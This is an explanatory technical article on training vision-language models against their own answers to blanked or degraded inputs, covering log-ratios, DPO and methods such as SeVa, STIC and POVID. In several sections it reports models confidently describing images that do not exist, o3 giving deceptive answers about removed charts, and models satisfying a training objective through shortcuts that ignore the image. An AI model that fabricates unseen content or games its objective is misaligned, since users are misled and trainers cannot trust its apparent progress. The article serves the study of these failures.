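# Using a model's own outputs on degraded inputs as training negatives

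## Comparing a model's answers with and without its context

A vision-language model, which takes an image along with text and replies in text, sometimes answers a question about a picture from general knowledge, without using the picture. Text-only models sometimes do something similar with documents and instructions. In one group of remedies, engineers run the model a second time with the picture, document or instruction removed or degraded. They then push the model away from the resulting output, either by training it or by adjusting how it picks its words. Such an output is usually called a *negative*. These negatives are easy to produce because nobody has to write or label them.

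Suppose an experimenter shows a model a photograph of a green banana and asks "What colour is the banana?", and the model answers "yellow". The photograph and the question together are the *full input*. The photograph is the *context*, the part the experimenter can remove. (In text-only work, the context is a document, an instruction or a hint.) Blanking out the photograph produces a *degraded input*, and the model's answer to that input is its *blind response*. If the blind response is also "yellow", the mistake probably came from the *language prior*, the model's tendency to give certain answers based on the question alone. The wrong answer is also a *hallucination*, meaning content that the image or document does not support.

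The example goes back at least to *RUBi* (Cadene, Dancette and colleagues, 2019), which described models that answer "yellow" whatever the picture shows. *RUBi* also reported that models trained on the questions alone got about 44% of the answers right on VQA v2, a large collection of questions about photographs, and about 16% on VQA-CP v2, where the common answers differ between training and test. Ordinary training does little to remove a prior, because the prior is a good guess as long as the examples are typical.

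Those were small models that chose from a fixed list of answers. More recent models mostly answer plain colour questions correctly, even when an object has an unusual colour. In *Pixels Versus Priors*, Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues (2025) recoloured everyday objects and asked three open models questions such as "What color is this strawberry?" about a blue strawberry. All three were right more than 80% of the time. In *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (2026) asked five open models a similar question and found that recolouring lowered accuracy by at most 7.3 percentage points.

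On other questions, models fall back on the prior. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that models tend to answer "2" when asked how many legs a peacock has in a picture that shows three. Adding sixteen worked examples to the prompt raised accuracy by 9.7 to 30.3 points across five model families. In the largest model tested, accuracy rose by 27.2 points on images edited to contradict the prior and by only 2.9 on ordinary ones. The model could evidently already read much of what was in the edited images, but the prior had outweighed it.

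*Seeing What Is Actually There* (Sun, Tu and colleagues, 2026) uses *counterfactual pairs*, two versions of an input that differ in one fact and so support different answers. GPT-5 scored 78.3% on the original images and 46.7% on the altered ones, and Claude Sonnet 4 scored 70.7% and 46.6%. This was a stress test in which the prompts deliberately reminded the model of what is usual before asking the question, and stronger models have since replaced both. The banana example is therefore best taken as an illustration of a real failure that depends a good deal on the question.

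### The log-ratio

A model can pick up the relevant evidence from a picture and still give a wrong answer. Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Words Speak Louder than Images*, gave models the sentence "Some women are playing \_\_ on the beach" with a photograph in which the women play soccer and the men volleyball. From the text alone a model may fill in "volleyball", and it may keep that word once it has the photograph. The researchers looked at cases where four models kept a wrong text-only guess in this way. When asked directly whether the right thing was in the image, the models still answered yes in 64% to 93% of those cases.

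It therefore makes sense to compare probabilities instead of final answers. For any answer *y*, the *log-ratio* is

$$\log p(y \mid \text{context, question}) - \log p(y \mid \text{question}).$$

The value is positive if the context made the answer more likely, negative if it made the answer less likely, and zero if it made no difference. The logarithms are natural, so a value of 1 means the context made the answer about 2.7 times as likely. The second term comes from running the same model on the degraded input.

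The quantity is older than vision-language models. Li, Galley and colleagues (2015), in *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models*, used it on chatbots that answered nearly everything with "I don't know". Asked "what is your name", their baseline model gave that reply a higher score than "My name is Robert". "I don't know" is a likely reply to almost any message, so they scored each reply *T* to a message *S* by

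$$\log p(T \mid S) - \lambda \log p(T),$$

where λ sets how heavily to penalise replies that are likely regardless of the message. With λ = 1 this is the log-ratio. They called the criterion maximum mutual information, a term they took from speech recognition, and applied it only when choosing replies, because they wanted to vary λ without retraining.

The subtracted term penalises fluent sentences as well as generic ones, so the model began to favour ungrammatical replies, which escaped the penalty. The researchers fixed this by applying the penalty only to the first few words. The same problem occurs with images. In *Mitigating Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models through Visual Contrastive Decoding*, Leng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) added increasing amounts of noise to a picture of a black banana and found that "yellow" and "green" became more probable as "black" became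 less probable. But they also warned that a model's predictions from a ruined image still reflect sound grammar and common sense, which should not be subtracted.

Two invented cases make the arithmetic concrete. In case A the banana in the photograph is green.

| Case A: answer | With the image | Without the image | Log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| green (correct) | 0.45 | 0.05 | +2.20 |
| yellow | 0.50 | 0.85 | −0.53 |
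| other | 0.05 | 0.10 | −0.69 |

The image multiplies the probability of "green" by nine, but "yellow" is still slightly more probable, so a model that picks its most probable answer gets the question wrong. The log-ratio is positive only for "green", the correct answer. People who propose learning from the contrast usually have this kind of case in mind.

In case B the banana is ripe and its correct colour is yellow.

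| Case B: answer | With the image | Without the image | Log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| yellow (correct) | 0.60 | 0.85 | −0.35 |
| brown | 0.30 | 0.10 | +1.10 |
| green | 0.10 | 0.05 | +0.69 |

Here the model answers correctly both with and without the image. But the correct answer is the only one with a negative log-ratio, and the wrong answer "brown" has the highest log-ratio. Perhaps the photograph shows a few dark spots on the skin, which introduced some doubt that the question alone did not.

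The same thing can happen with other numbers, because no probability can exceed 1 and so an answer's log-ratio can't exceed −log p(*y* | question). That limit is 0.16 for "yellow", which has probability 0.85 without the image, and 3.00 for "green", which has probability 0.05. When the model is already confident in the right answer without the image, even a perfect photograph can add almost nothing to that answer's log-ratio, and a small drop in confidence makes it negative. The log-ratio measures how much the context changed an answer's probability, not whether the answer is correct.

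Real data show both patterns. *Focusing Where Vision Matters* (Lee and Hwang, 2026) averages the log-ratio over the words of an answer, using a blurred image as the degraded input. A sentence about a white cat sitting by its bowl scored 0.923 with the matching photograph, 0.409 with a photograph of a cat that was not white, and −0.520 with a photograph of a dog. Among single words, "black" scored 6.08 and "of" scored 0.01. These results are what one would hope for, but the values for the reference answers skewed negative on GQA and SQA, two question sets that researchers consider to rely on text. This is case B on a larger scale. The measurements came from a model at an early stage of its training on images, and a fully trained one might show the effect less.

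The contrast is also harder to interpret in long descriptions. In *Reducing Object Hallucination in LVLMs via Emphasizing Image-negative Tokens*, Shen, Wu and Rajan (2026) sorted the tokens (words or pieces of words) in 500 image descriptions by whether noise in the image lowered their probability, raised it or left it about the same. Most of the hallucinated objects and most of the real ones fell in the last group. Their example is the phrase "Nintendo Wii console". The image affects the opening "N", but the next pieces follow almost automatically from the text already written. A contrast near zero may therefore mean only that the earlier text already made the token likely.

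### Preference pairs and the DPO loss

The most common way to train on such a contrast is with *preference pairs*. A preference pair consists of a chosen and a rejected response to the same prompt, and usually a person or another model decides which is which. Degraded inputs remove the need for a judge, because the response to the full input is chosen and the response to the degraded input is rejected. During training, both responses are paired with the full input.

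Older methods first trained a separate reward model on the pairs and then used reinforcement learning to raise the reward. *Direct preference optimization*, or DPO, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced, does without the reward model and trains on the pairs directly. For one pair, the loss that training tries to make small is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[g(y_w) - g(y_l)]\big), \quad \text{where } g(y) = \log p_{\text{new}}(y \mid x) - \log p_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x).$$

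Here *x* is the prompt (the full input), *y*<sub>w</sub> the chosen response and *y*<sub>l</sub> the rejected one. The model in training assigns the probabilities *p*<sub>new</sub>. The *reference model*, which assigns *p*<sub>ref</sub>, is a frozen model, normally a copy of the model in training made before this stage began. The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1.

The quantity *g* compares the trained model with its frozen copy, so the square bracket measures how much more the chosen response's likelihood has risen during training than the rejected one's. The bracket starts at zero, and the loss falls as it grows. Each update raises the chosen response's likelihood relative to the rejected one's, and pairs that the model still ranks in the wrong order have more influence on the update. The constant β controls how far the model can drift from the frozen copy. A small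 β allows more drift because the bracket must grow much larger before the loss levels off.

*g* differs from the log-ratio in that DPO compares two models on one input, while the log-ratio compares two inputs under one model. However, when the DPO pairs are made from full and degraded inputs, the optimum of the DPO loss depends on the log-ratio.

The loss depends only on the difference inside the bracket, so it can improve even as the chosen response becomes less likely, provided the rejected one falls faster. *MDPO* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) reports that this often happens during training. The loss also does not require the model to use the image. If the pair from case A prefers "green" over "yellow", the model could satisfy it by examining the banana, or by learning to avoid the word "yellow" whenever a question mentions bananas, which would spoil its answer in case B. The second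 route is a *shortcut*, a way of satisfying the training objective without using the context. This worry has some experimental support. *MDPO* removed the images from 10,000 preference pairs and trained a small vision-language model on the remaining text. The model scored about as well on a hallucination benchmark as the same model trained with the images.

Pairs of this kind use *response contrast*, in which the responses differ and the input stays the same. *Input contrast* instead scores one response under two inputs. For example, "green" should be more probable with the real photograph than with a damaged one. Xie, Li and colleagues (2024), in *V-DPO*, trained on both kinds and found that their method did particularly well with input contrast. *VEPO* (2026) argues that a model can satisfy a contrast between two answers using language priors alone, so it uses input contrast, blacking out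 only the patches of the image that matter for the question.

### Other places to apply the contrast

Training pairs treat a response as a whole, but the comparison can also provide a signal for each token. *PEAR* (2026), a reinforcement-learning method, compares each token's probability with and without the image and uses the size of the change to measure how much the token depends on the image. This measure is never negative, so by itself it does not distinguish tokens that the image made more likely from those it made less likely.

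*Contrastive decoding* changes how a model chooses tokens without changing its weights. It subtracts a worse set of predictions from the normal ones. Leng and colleagues get the worse predictions by adding noise to the image. Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, get them by removing the document, and credit the dialogue work as a forerunner. In their example, the document lists three World Cup victories for Argentina, but the model still answers "Two", partly because it relies on outdated training data.

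The contrast can also be applied to a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while producing an answer. A *steering vector* is a direction added to those activations, usually the average difference in activations between two sets of prompts. Golovanevsky and colleagues made theirs by showing a model the same recoloured object twice and changing only the wording of the question, which asked once about "this" strawberry and once about "most" strawberries. Adding the difference moved 92.5% of colour answers from the usual colour to the one in the picture.

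In all four uses, the difference between the two runs includes every effect of removing the context. Without the photograph, the model may give a different colour, but it may also write a shorter answer, hedge more, or say that it cannot see a picture. A method that acts on the difference acts on all of these changes at once. The model may therefore learn to use the missing input, or it may learn some easier way to tell the two sets of outputs apart.

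## What models say when part of the input is removed

An engineer can degrade an input in several ways, each of which leaves the model some information to use. The examples below are invented.

| Degradation | Example | What the model still has |
|---|---|---|
| No image | "What colour is the banana?" with no photograph | The question, and any wording that mentions a picture |
| Black image | A black rectangle the size of the photograph | The question, and the fact that someone attached a picture |
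| Gaussian noise | Random speckle instead of the photograph | The question, and a picture with texture but no objects |
| Crop or mask | A black patch over the banana | The question, the rest of the scene and perhaps the banana's outline |
| Unrelated image | A photograph of a parked car | The question, and a readable picture of something else |
| Missing document | "How many days of leave does the attached contract allow?" with no contract | The question, and general knowledge about contracts |
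| Misleading instruction | The real photograph, plus "Assume that every banana is yellow" | The whole original input, plus a push towards a wrong answer |

Some leftover references to a removed input are easy to overlook. *OneScene-Bench* (Suhas, Das and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can combine two photographs of the same place. When it withholds the photographs, it keeps prompts that open with "These two images". *I Don't Miss You, but I Do* (2026) also deletes the withheld input from the prompt's list of inputs, except in one dataset where the prompt names the missing camera views. The prompt in a "no image" test can therefore contain a false claim that there is an image, no mention of one, or a statement that it is missing.

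The type of noise also varies between studies. Leng and colleagues added it to the real photograph, where faint shapes can survive, while Hong and Quan (2026), in *To See or To Please*, used pure noise. Unrelated images vary in how similar they are to the right one. Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, paired a question about one chest X-ray with either a different chest X-ray or a picture from another field. The wrong X-ray still shows what chest X-rays usually show, and it might even show what the question asks about. In an audit of 3,000 such pairs, this was plausible for two.

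### Three kinds of output

Without the picture, a model may fabricate an answer, refuse and note that the picture is missing, or guess correctly. *Probing Vision-Language Understanding through the Visual Entailment Task* (2025) gives examples of fabrication from a task in which the model decides whether a picture supports a statement. Given an all-black image and a statement about basketball players, the model justified its verdict by describing "two individuals wearing basketball jerseys". In another case it described a person washing dishes at a sink. The model apparently took these details from the statements it was supposed to check.

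In Hong and Quan's experiments, a typical refusal begins "The image you provided is completely black". A correct guess would be "yellow" when a hidden banana is yellow.

Only the fabricated answer is plainly a bad output. The refusal is accurate and the guess is right, so using either as a negative can do harm. In a preference pair, the rejected response is paired with the full input, for which "the image is completely black" is false. The model can learn to avoid that sentence without learning anything about bananas, and it may avoid the sentence even when the picture really is black. Training against a correct guess pushes the model away from the right answer, as in case B.

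A single response can fit more than one category. Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) found in *Mirage* that models given no image often answered correctly and supported the answer with a detailed description of an image they had made up. On yes/no questions, some models replied that the object was not there because the image was black, which is both a refusal and an answer. Labeling only the final answer would miss these overlaps.

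Models don't always fabricate the most ordinary case either. Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro to describe and diagnose medical images that did not exist, such as brain scans and photographs of skin, and repeated each request 200 times. "Normal" was among the most common results, but the model named a disease much more often. Ahmed and colleagues suggest that this happens because pictures usually enter training data when they show something noteworthy. Using these diagnoses as negatives might simply train the model to report disease less often, whatever the scan showed.

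### Nine models and a black image

Models vary widely in how often they fabricate. Hong and Quan put 1,000 questions to each of nine open-weight models, which anyone can download. Of the questions, 350 asked whether an object was present, 250 concerned spatial relations, 250 needed outside knowledge, and 150 asked for a count. They paired each question with four images in turn, which were its own photograph, a black image, noise, and a photograph that contained none of the objects in the question. Another language model judged the responses, and a manual check of 200 samples put its accuracy at about 95%.

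| Model | Invents an answer: black image (%) | Invents an answer: noise (%) | Asserts absent objects: unrelated image (%) | Correct with the photograph (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 1.1 | 0.3 | 14.3 | 75.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 4.7 | 2.6 | 12.2 | 75.1 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 14.2 | 17.6 | 37.8 | 68.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 40.4 | 9.4 | 9.7 | 73.5 |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 45.8 | 57.8 | 37.8 | 69.9 |
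| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 45.8 | 67.9 | 15.1 | 72.1 |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 76.6 | 57.5 | 32.1 | 69.0 |
| Pixtral-12B | 91.0 | 52.3 | 54.2 | 66.9 |
| Molmo2-4B | 99.4 | 79.1 | 37.1 | 71.3 |

Accuracy with the photograph varies by less than nine points across models, while the rate at which they invent answers about a black image ranges from 1.1% to 99.4%. Molmo2-4B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B are less than a point apart in accuracy, but Molmo2-4B invents answers more than twice as often. Replacing the black image with noise also changes the rate, lowering Pixtral-12B's by almost 39 points and raising Qwen2.5-VL-7B's by 22.

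Given a black image, Molmo2-4B answered almost every question as though it could see, but not all of those answers were wrong. Hong and Quan counted any committed answer, and they acknowledge that general knowledge is enough for some questions. Many were also yes/no questions, which a guess often gets right.

### Does the blank image register?

A model might answer a question about a black image because the blackness had no effect on it, or in spite of an effect. To tell these apart, Hong and Quan took six fixed sentences, such as "The image is completely black", and measured how much more probable each became when the black image replaced the photograph. For a sentence *a* and a question *q*, the score is

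$$S(a \mid \text{black}, q) - S(a \mid \text{photograph}, q),$$

where *S* is the average log-probability per token. This is the log-ratio with its sign reversed and averaged over tokens, applied to a remark about the image instead of an answer. They took the highest score among the six sentences and said that the blank image *registered* if it exceeded 1.5. At that value the sentence's probability per token has risen about 4.5 times.

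They also tested whether the blank image changed the output. At each position in the response, they compared the probabilities of all possible next tokens *y* using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

$$\sum_y p(y \mid \text{photograph}, q)\,\log\frac{p(y \mid \text{photograph}, q)}{p(y \mid \text{black}, q)}.$$

This is the average log-ratio, weighted by the probabilities the model assigns when it has the photograph. It is zero if the photograph makes no difference. For the invented bananas, it is 0.69 in case A and 0.19 in case B. Hong and Quan averaged it over the 30% of positions where it was highest, and counted the output as changed if that average exceeded 1.0.

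Combining both tests with the model's actual response sorts all 9,000 pairs of a model and a question into four groups:

| Blank image registers | Output changes | Response | Share of pairs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | not considered | not considered | 5.6 |
| Yes | No | not considered | 18.6 |
| Yes | Yes | Commits to an answer | 28.1 |
| Yes | Yes | Refuses | 47.8 |

The total share of fabrications is 46.6%, the average of the nine models' black-image rates. The 28.1% figure is lower because it excludes the top two rows, where most pairs also ended in an answer.

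Hong and Quan call the 28.1% "visual sycophancy", although no user was pressing the model for an answer. The size of this group depends on the cutoff for counting an output as changed, and raising it from 0.5 to 2.0 shrinks the group from 35.8% to 14.7%. The fabrications are also hard to recognize from the text alone. Two annotators reviewed a sample of responses without seeing the scores or model names. They agreed on 25 responses from this group, and in 20 of those they found no sign that the image had been blank.

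Hong and Quan also trained simple classifiers on the models' internal activations. In all nine models, a classifier could tell a black image from a photograph with at least 99% accuracy, so the missing picture is clearly detectable from the activations. They did not test whether this information affects the models' answers.

### The correction

Earlier versions of the paper reported a much worse result, with 75.9% of pairs in the visual sycophancy group and no refusals. Hong and Quan had counted the model's response to the black image as a fabrication whenever it was more probable than the best fixed refusal sentence, without reading the response to see whether it was itself a refusal.

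A model nearly always assigns a higher probability to its own response than to a sentence someone else wrote, even when both describe the image as black. The test therefore counted 6,827 of the 6,828 pairs that reached it as fabrications, although 4,299 of those were refusals. The error was clearest for Qwen3-VL-32B, which fabricated an answer for 1.1% of black images, yet the old rule put 98.9% of its pairs in the sycophancy group.

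Hong and Quan relabelled the existing responses without rerunning any experiments. The rates in the nine-model table stayed the same, but one conclusion reversed. Under the old labels, more accurate models seemed to fabricate more (a rank correlation of +0.60 across the nine models), while under the new ones they fabricate less (−0.65). Larger models still fall in the sycophancy group more often than smaller ones of the same generation. The share rises from 25.5% to 40.1% between the 7B and 72B versions of Qwen2.5-VL, and from 34.3% to 48.0% between the 11B and 90B versions of Llama 3.2. The newer Qwen3-VL models mostly refuse, perhaps because of changes in their later training, though the data aren't enough to confirm this.

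Hong and Quan had assumed that any response to a black image must be a hallucination, since the image contains nothing to describe. An engineer making negatives can easily repeat this mistake by putting every blind response in the rejected column. Hong and Quan themselves had used the old labels to choose pairs for a training run that failed.

### Refusal depends on the prompt

Even Qwen3-VL-32B does not always refuse. When Suhas and colleagues withheld the photographs, it refused none of their 1,300 questions. The tasks were different, and the images were absent instead of black, but the prompts may also have contributed, because they demanded a bare answer, such as a single integer with no explanation. In a separate study by Ahmed and colleagues, an instruction to answer directly increased how often Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered as though a blank or wrong image supported the question, from 44.7%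 to 89.9%.

Refusal rates also vary by task. In the experiment by Suhas and colleagues, Gemma-4-31B refused all 300 questions about whether two views were consistent and 293 of 300 about which objects were closer together, but only 21 of 700 counting questions.

Models from the large companies show the same spread. Asadi and colleagues wrote 200 questions about images but supplied no images. The leading models of late 2025, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, confidently described the nonexistent pictures more than 60% of the time on average. With extra instructions of the kind evaluators often add, most of them did so 90% to 100% of the time.

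Some developers now train against this behaviour. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a test on chart questions with all the charts removed. The older model o3 gave a deceptive answer in 87% of cases, and gpt-5-thinking in 9%. During training, OpenAI had removed important content from some requests and rewarded the model for admitting it could not do the task.

Missing documents have had less attention. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, covers 500 prompts with missing attachments or unfilled placeholders. Mythos Preview avoided inventing the missing content in 93.8% of them, compared with 80.8% for the best earlier Claude model. As models improve, removing an attachment will more often produce a refusal than a fabrication.

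### Questions that need no picture

Correct guesses are also common, although their exact frequency is hard to determine. In an exploratory run, Ahmed and colleagues removed the images from 4,751 questions and gave the questions to five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. At least one model answered correctly on 2,190 questions (46%).

Much of that figure could be luck. For 61.0% of the multiple-choice questions, at least one of the five models was right, but five models guessing independently at random would have reached 69.9%. For yes/no questions, the figures were 86.2% and 96.9%. The models probably fell below chance because they sometimes declined or returned nothing and tended to make the same guesses. The remaining open-ended questions are more informative because random guessing rarely succeeds on them. For 17.5% of these, at least one model answered correctly.

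Accuracy without the image depends heavily on the subject. At least one model, without the image, was right on 83% of a set of multiple-choice questions about chest X-rays but on only 8% of questions about scanned documents. Averaged over the models, the image raised accuracy by 77 points on the documents and by about one point on a set of expert medical questions. On those medical questions, answers given with and without the image are about equally likely to be right, so a preference for one over the other is weak evidence of quality.

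Ahmed and colleagues also kept empty responses separate from refusals. This was necessary because GPT-5.5 returned nothing for 78.9% of the questions without images. Counting these as refusals would have made the model look very cautious, and using them as negatives would have taught a model little more than to write something.

In *DRScaffold*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a set of questions about crowded scenes and discarded the ones that two text-only models both answered correctly, which were about a fifth of the set. Asadi and colleagues found that four leading models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy on average across six established tests when the images were removed.

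Some of these correct answers come from patterns in the tests. Asadi and colleagues trained a small text-only model on a public set of chest X-ray questions without the X-rays. On questions held back from training, it beat the leading vision-language models and outscored radiologists by more than ten percentage points on average. They also found that GPT-5.1 became less accurate when they told it the image was missing and asked it to guess. Asking a model to guess will therefore miss some of the questions that can be answered without the image.

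The same patterns can produce the answer when the image is present. *Mirage Probes* (2026) points out that the output alone does not show whether a model relied on the image, so the paper compares each answer with the one the model gives without the image. If the two match, the chosen response in a preference pair may be no better grounded than the rejected one.

### Training a model to decline

Ahmed and colleagues used degraded inputs to teach the model to refuse. For these inputs, they wrote target responses saying that the image was blank or did not show what the question asked about, rather than collecting the model's blind responses as negatives. After a preliminary stage that trained the model to match questions with the right images, they showed it each question four times: with the correct image, a blank one, a wrong one from the same field and a wrong one from another field.

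Qwen2.5-VL-7B's rate of unsupported answers, averaged over four training runs, fell from 73.9% to 0.4% on blank images and from 23.7% to 3.5% on images from another field. On wrong images from the same field, it fell only from 37.5% to 24.4%. The model also declined to answer more often when the image was correct, in 14.8% of cases, up from 2.6%. The automatic judge overestimated unsupported answers compared with human labels, so the true rates are probably somewhat lower.

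A version of the model trained only on correct and blank images stopped answering any questions about blank images. But when the image was wrong, it still answered as though the image were relevant 91.6% of the time. It had learned to recognise blank images, which is much easier than checking whether an image fits the question.

### Sorting the outputs before training

Anyone who plans to use blind responses as negatives first needs to find out which of the three kinds the model produces. Published rates are only a rough guide. Qwen2.5-VL-7B invented answers for 45.8% of black images in Hong and Quan's experiment and 73.9% in Ahmed and colleagues' experiment, which used different questions and a different judge. The check has to use the same model, prompt and degradation as the planned training. Comparing a sample of responses with the known answers identifies the correct guesses, and searching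 for remarks about a missing or blank image finds most refusals.

With black images and Hong and Quan's questions, Qwen3-VL-32B would produce about 11 invented answers per 1,000 questions, so nearly all the training examples would pair an answer with a remark that the picture is black. Molmo2-4B would produce 994 invented answers per 1,000 questions, and those examples would pair two answers, which in some cases would be the same.

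## Training on pairs: the full-input answer over the degraded-input answer

The plainest way to train against degraded-input responses has four steps:

1. Show the model the full input and record its response.
2. Show it the degraded input with the same question and record that response.
3. Label the first response chosen and the second rejected, and drop the pair if the two are identical.
4. Train the model with DPO on the remaining pairs, presenting the full input each time.

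In case A, a useful pair would rank "green" above "yellow", but nobody checks that "green" is right. The label only records which input produced each response.

### SeVa, STIC and POVID

Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Supervised Visual Preference Alignment*, followed these steps almost exactly and called the method SeVa. They took 16,000 questions about images that contain text, such as "Who is the author of this book?", and distorted each image to get the rejected response. In about half the pairs the two responses were identical, and dropping these left roughly 8,000. They then trained LLaVA-1.5, an open vision-language model from 2023, for one pass through the data with β set to 0.1.

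The 7-billion-parameter version rose from 30.5 to 37.2 on MM-Vet, a set of open-ended questions that GPT-4 grades, and the 13-billion-parameter version rose from 35.4 to 41.0. Ordinary supervised training on 102,000 labelled examples from the same two question sets raised the smaller model's score only to 32.5. The gain on POPE, which asks yes/no questions about whether an object is present, was much smaller (85.9 to 86.7), and accuracy on GQA fell from 62.0 to 60.7.

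Zhu and colleagues compared six distortions. Weak noise gave the best MM-Vet score (37.2), followed by a mixture of standard image distortions (37.0). Strong noise gave 34.6 and random cropping 33.8. They concluded that the best negatives are "hard" ones, wrong but still plausible. Yet mirroring the image gave 33.7, a gain of 3.2 points, even though a mirrored photograph contains every object in the original. The researchers suggest that mirrored text is harder to read, which would fit their training questions. Part of the gain may also come from something other than lost visual information.

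The trained models also wrote longer answers on MM-Vet, which are not always better. To illustrate recovered world knowledge, Zhu and colleagues show a still from *Casablanca*. The original model describes two men in suits, while the trained model names the film but wrongly says that Sydney Greenstreet plays Victor Laszlo, who was played by Paul Henreid.

Deng, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Large Vision Language Models with Self-Training on Image Comprehension*, changed how both descriptions in the pair were produced. Their method, STIC, had LLaVA-1.6-7B describe 6,000 unlabelled photographs. The chosen description came from the real photograph and a prompt that led the model through the scene step by step. For about half the photographs, the rejected description came from the real photograph and a "bad" prompt, such as an instruction to include imagined objects. For the other half,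 it came from an ordinary prompt and a copy of the photograph with shifted colours or reduced resolution.

Their examples show that some of these negatives do not come from language priors. In the original photograph, a skier wears a blue and yellow jacket. After the colour shift, the model described a purple jacket under a purple sky, which may well describe the altered picture accurately. At low resolution, it wrote that the person was "likely skiing or snowboarding", which is vague but not false. Training against these responses penalises a wrong colour in the first case and hedging in the second.

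STIC also adds a term to the DPO loss that directly raises the probability of the chosen response:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} - \alpha \log p_{\text{new}}(y_w \mid x).$$

After the preference stage, Deng and colleagues trained the model further on 5,000 old instruction examples with its own image descriptions added to the prompts. The average over seven benchmarks rose from 54.7 to 58.7. About 1.1 points of that came from letting the model describe each image before answering. To find out how much the negatives contributed, they repeated the first stage with ordinary supervised training on the chosen descriptions alone:

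| Training | ScienceQA | TextVQA | LLaVA-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.9 | 60.3 | 77.3 |
| Chosen descriptions only | 71.8 | 63.7 | 76.7 |
| Chosen and rejected descriptions | 75.3 | 65.2 | 79.2 |

The negatives helped on all three benchmarks, but more than two thirds of the improvement on TextVQA remained without them. Doubling the number of photographs to 12,000 increased the LLaVA-Bench gain from 1.9 to 3.1 points.

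Zhou, Cui and colleagues (2024) introduced POVID, the earliest of the three methods, in *Aligning Modalities in Vision Large Language Models via Preference Fine-tuning*. They took 17,000 examples from LLaVA's training data and used the existing reference answers as the chosen responses. In the first stage, GPT-4V made the rejected responses by inserting plausible errors, such as objects that often occur with those in the image, wrong colours or wrong relations between things. In the second stage, they added negatives from noised images.

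POVID produces these noise negatives one word at a time. At each position the model receives the noised image and the correct answer up to that point, and its most probable next word goes into the rejected response. The two responses therefore differ only where the noise changes the model's choice. In one example the text so far mentions a knife, and the correct next word is "plate". At a moderate noise level the model's most probable word is "fork", which often appears alongside knives, so training against it could counter a language prior. At the highest level the most probable word is "pixel", because the noise has become the most noticeable thing in the picture, and training against that word only teaches the model not to talk about noise.

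POVID also differs from the four-step procedure in that its loss scores the noise-induced response given the noised image, not the clean one. The update makes "fork" less probable when the image is noisy, and any effect on clean images depends on that change generalizing to them.

Zhou and colleagues measured the share of image descriptions that mention an object not in the picture:

| POVID training for LLaVA-1.5-7B | Descriptions with an absent object (%) | POPE |
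|---|---|---|
| None | 66.8 | 85.90 |
| Noise negatives only | 50.4 | 85.19 |
| GPT-4V errors only | 39.6 | 86.04 |
| Both | 31.8 | 86.90 |

Using errors from GPT-4V, a separate and stronger model, as negatives helped more than using the trained model's own outputs on noised images. The paper describes those outputs as helping on every benchmark, but used alone they slightly lowered the POPE score.

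### Sorting out negatives that happen to be right

*Strengthening Multimodal Large Language Model with Bootstrapped Preference Optimization* (2024) introduced BPO, which treats the bias from pretraining as an old preference that a new preference for grounded answers should replace. According to Sun, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Low-Level Visual Hallucinations Requires Self-Awareness*, BPO's negatives come from added noise and from errors that the language-model part of the system inserts into good answers. This is close to POVID's method without GPT-4V.

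Sun and colleagues masked parts of correct answers and had a model fill the gaps without the image. They also made a version of each answer with "I don't know" in the gaps, and ranked it between the correct answer and the invented one. Most of the other methods have only two ranks, so they rank a refusal on the degraded input as low as a fabrication.

A model can still guess correctly from a degraded input, a separate problem that Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025) addressed through the loss function in *Debiasing Multimodal Large Language Models via Noise-Aware Preference Optimization*. They generated two types of negative, one by masking the whole image and the other by masking the whole question. In one example, the model is given a photograph of a polar bear and asked whether the bear is white. With the photograph masked, it answers that the bear is brown. With the question masked, it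 describes the polar bear at length without answering the question. They paired both responses, as negatives, with a chosen response from RLAIF-V, an existing preference dataset, and also kept the dataset's original pairs.

If the photograph had shown a brown bear, the blind response would have been correct. To limit the damage from such pairs, they replaced the DPO loss on the masked-input pairs with

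$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NaPO}} = \frac{1}{q}\big(1 - \sigma(m)^q\big), \quad \text{where } m = \beta\,[g(y_w) - g(y_l)].$$

As *q* approaches 0, this becomes the DPO loss. Each pair's gradient equals the DPO gradient multiplied by σ(*m*)<sup>*q*</sup>. DPO gives the most influence to pairs the model still ranks against their labels, but this factor is small for those pairs and reduces their influence, especially when *q* is large. After labelling 100 examples by hand, the researchers found that mislabelled pairs tended to have smaller margins between the two responses, so they set *q* higher when the average margin in a batch is small. A correctly labelled but difficult pair would also have a small margin, so the method may reduce the influence of some of the more useful pairs too.

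Before this training, LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 0.0 on VLind-Bench, where a higher score means less reliance on language priors. DPO on the original RLAIF-V pairs raised the score to 25.4, adding the masked-input pairs raised it to 32.2, and switching to the new loss raised it to 44.0. Changing how doubtful negatives were handled therefore helped more than adding the negatives did. The 13-billion-parameter model, trained for one pass instead of four, reached only 25.1 with the full method, compared with 21.2 for DPO on the original pairs.

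### P2-DPO and ViPSy

Two methods from 2026 also improve the input used to generate the chosen response. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *P2-DPO*, observe that a model often attends to the right part of an image but still answers wrongly. They find the region that gets the most attention and show the model the original image with an enlarged crop of that region. The model's answer becomes the chosen response, and its answer with the region erased becomes the rejected one. Training uses the original image, so the model is trained to give the chosen answer without the crop.

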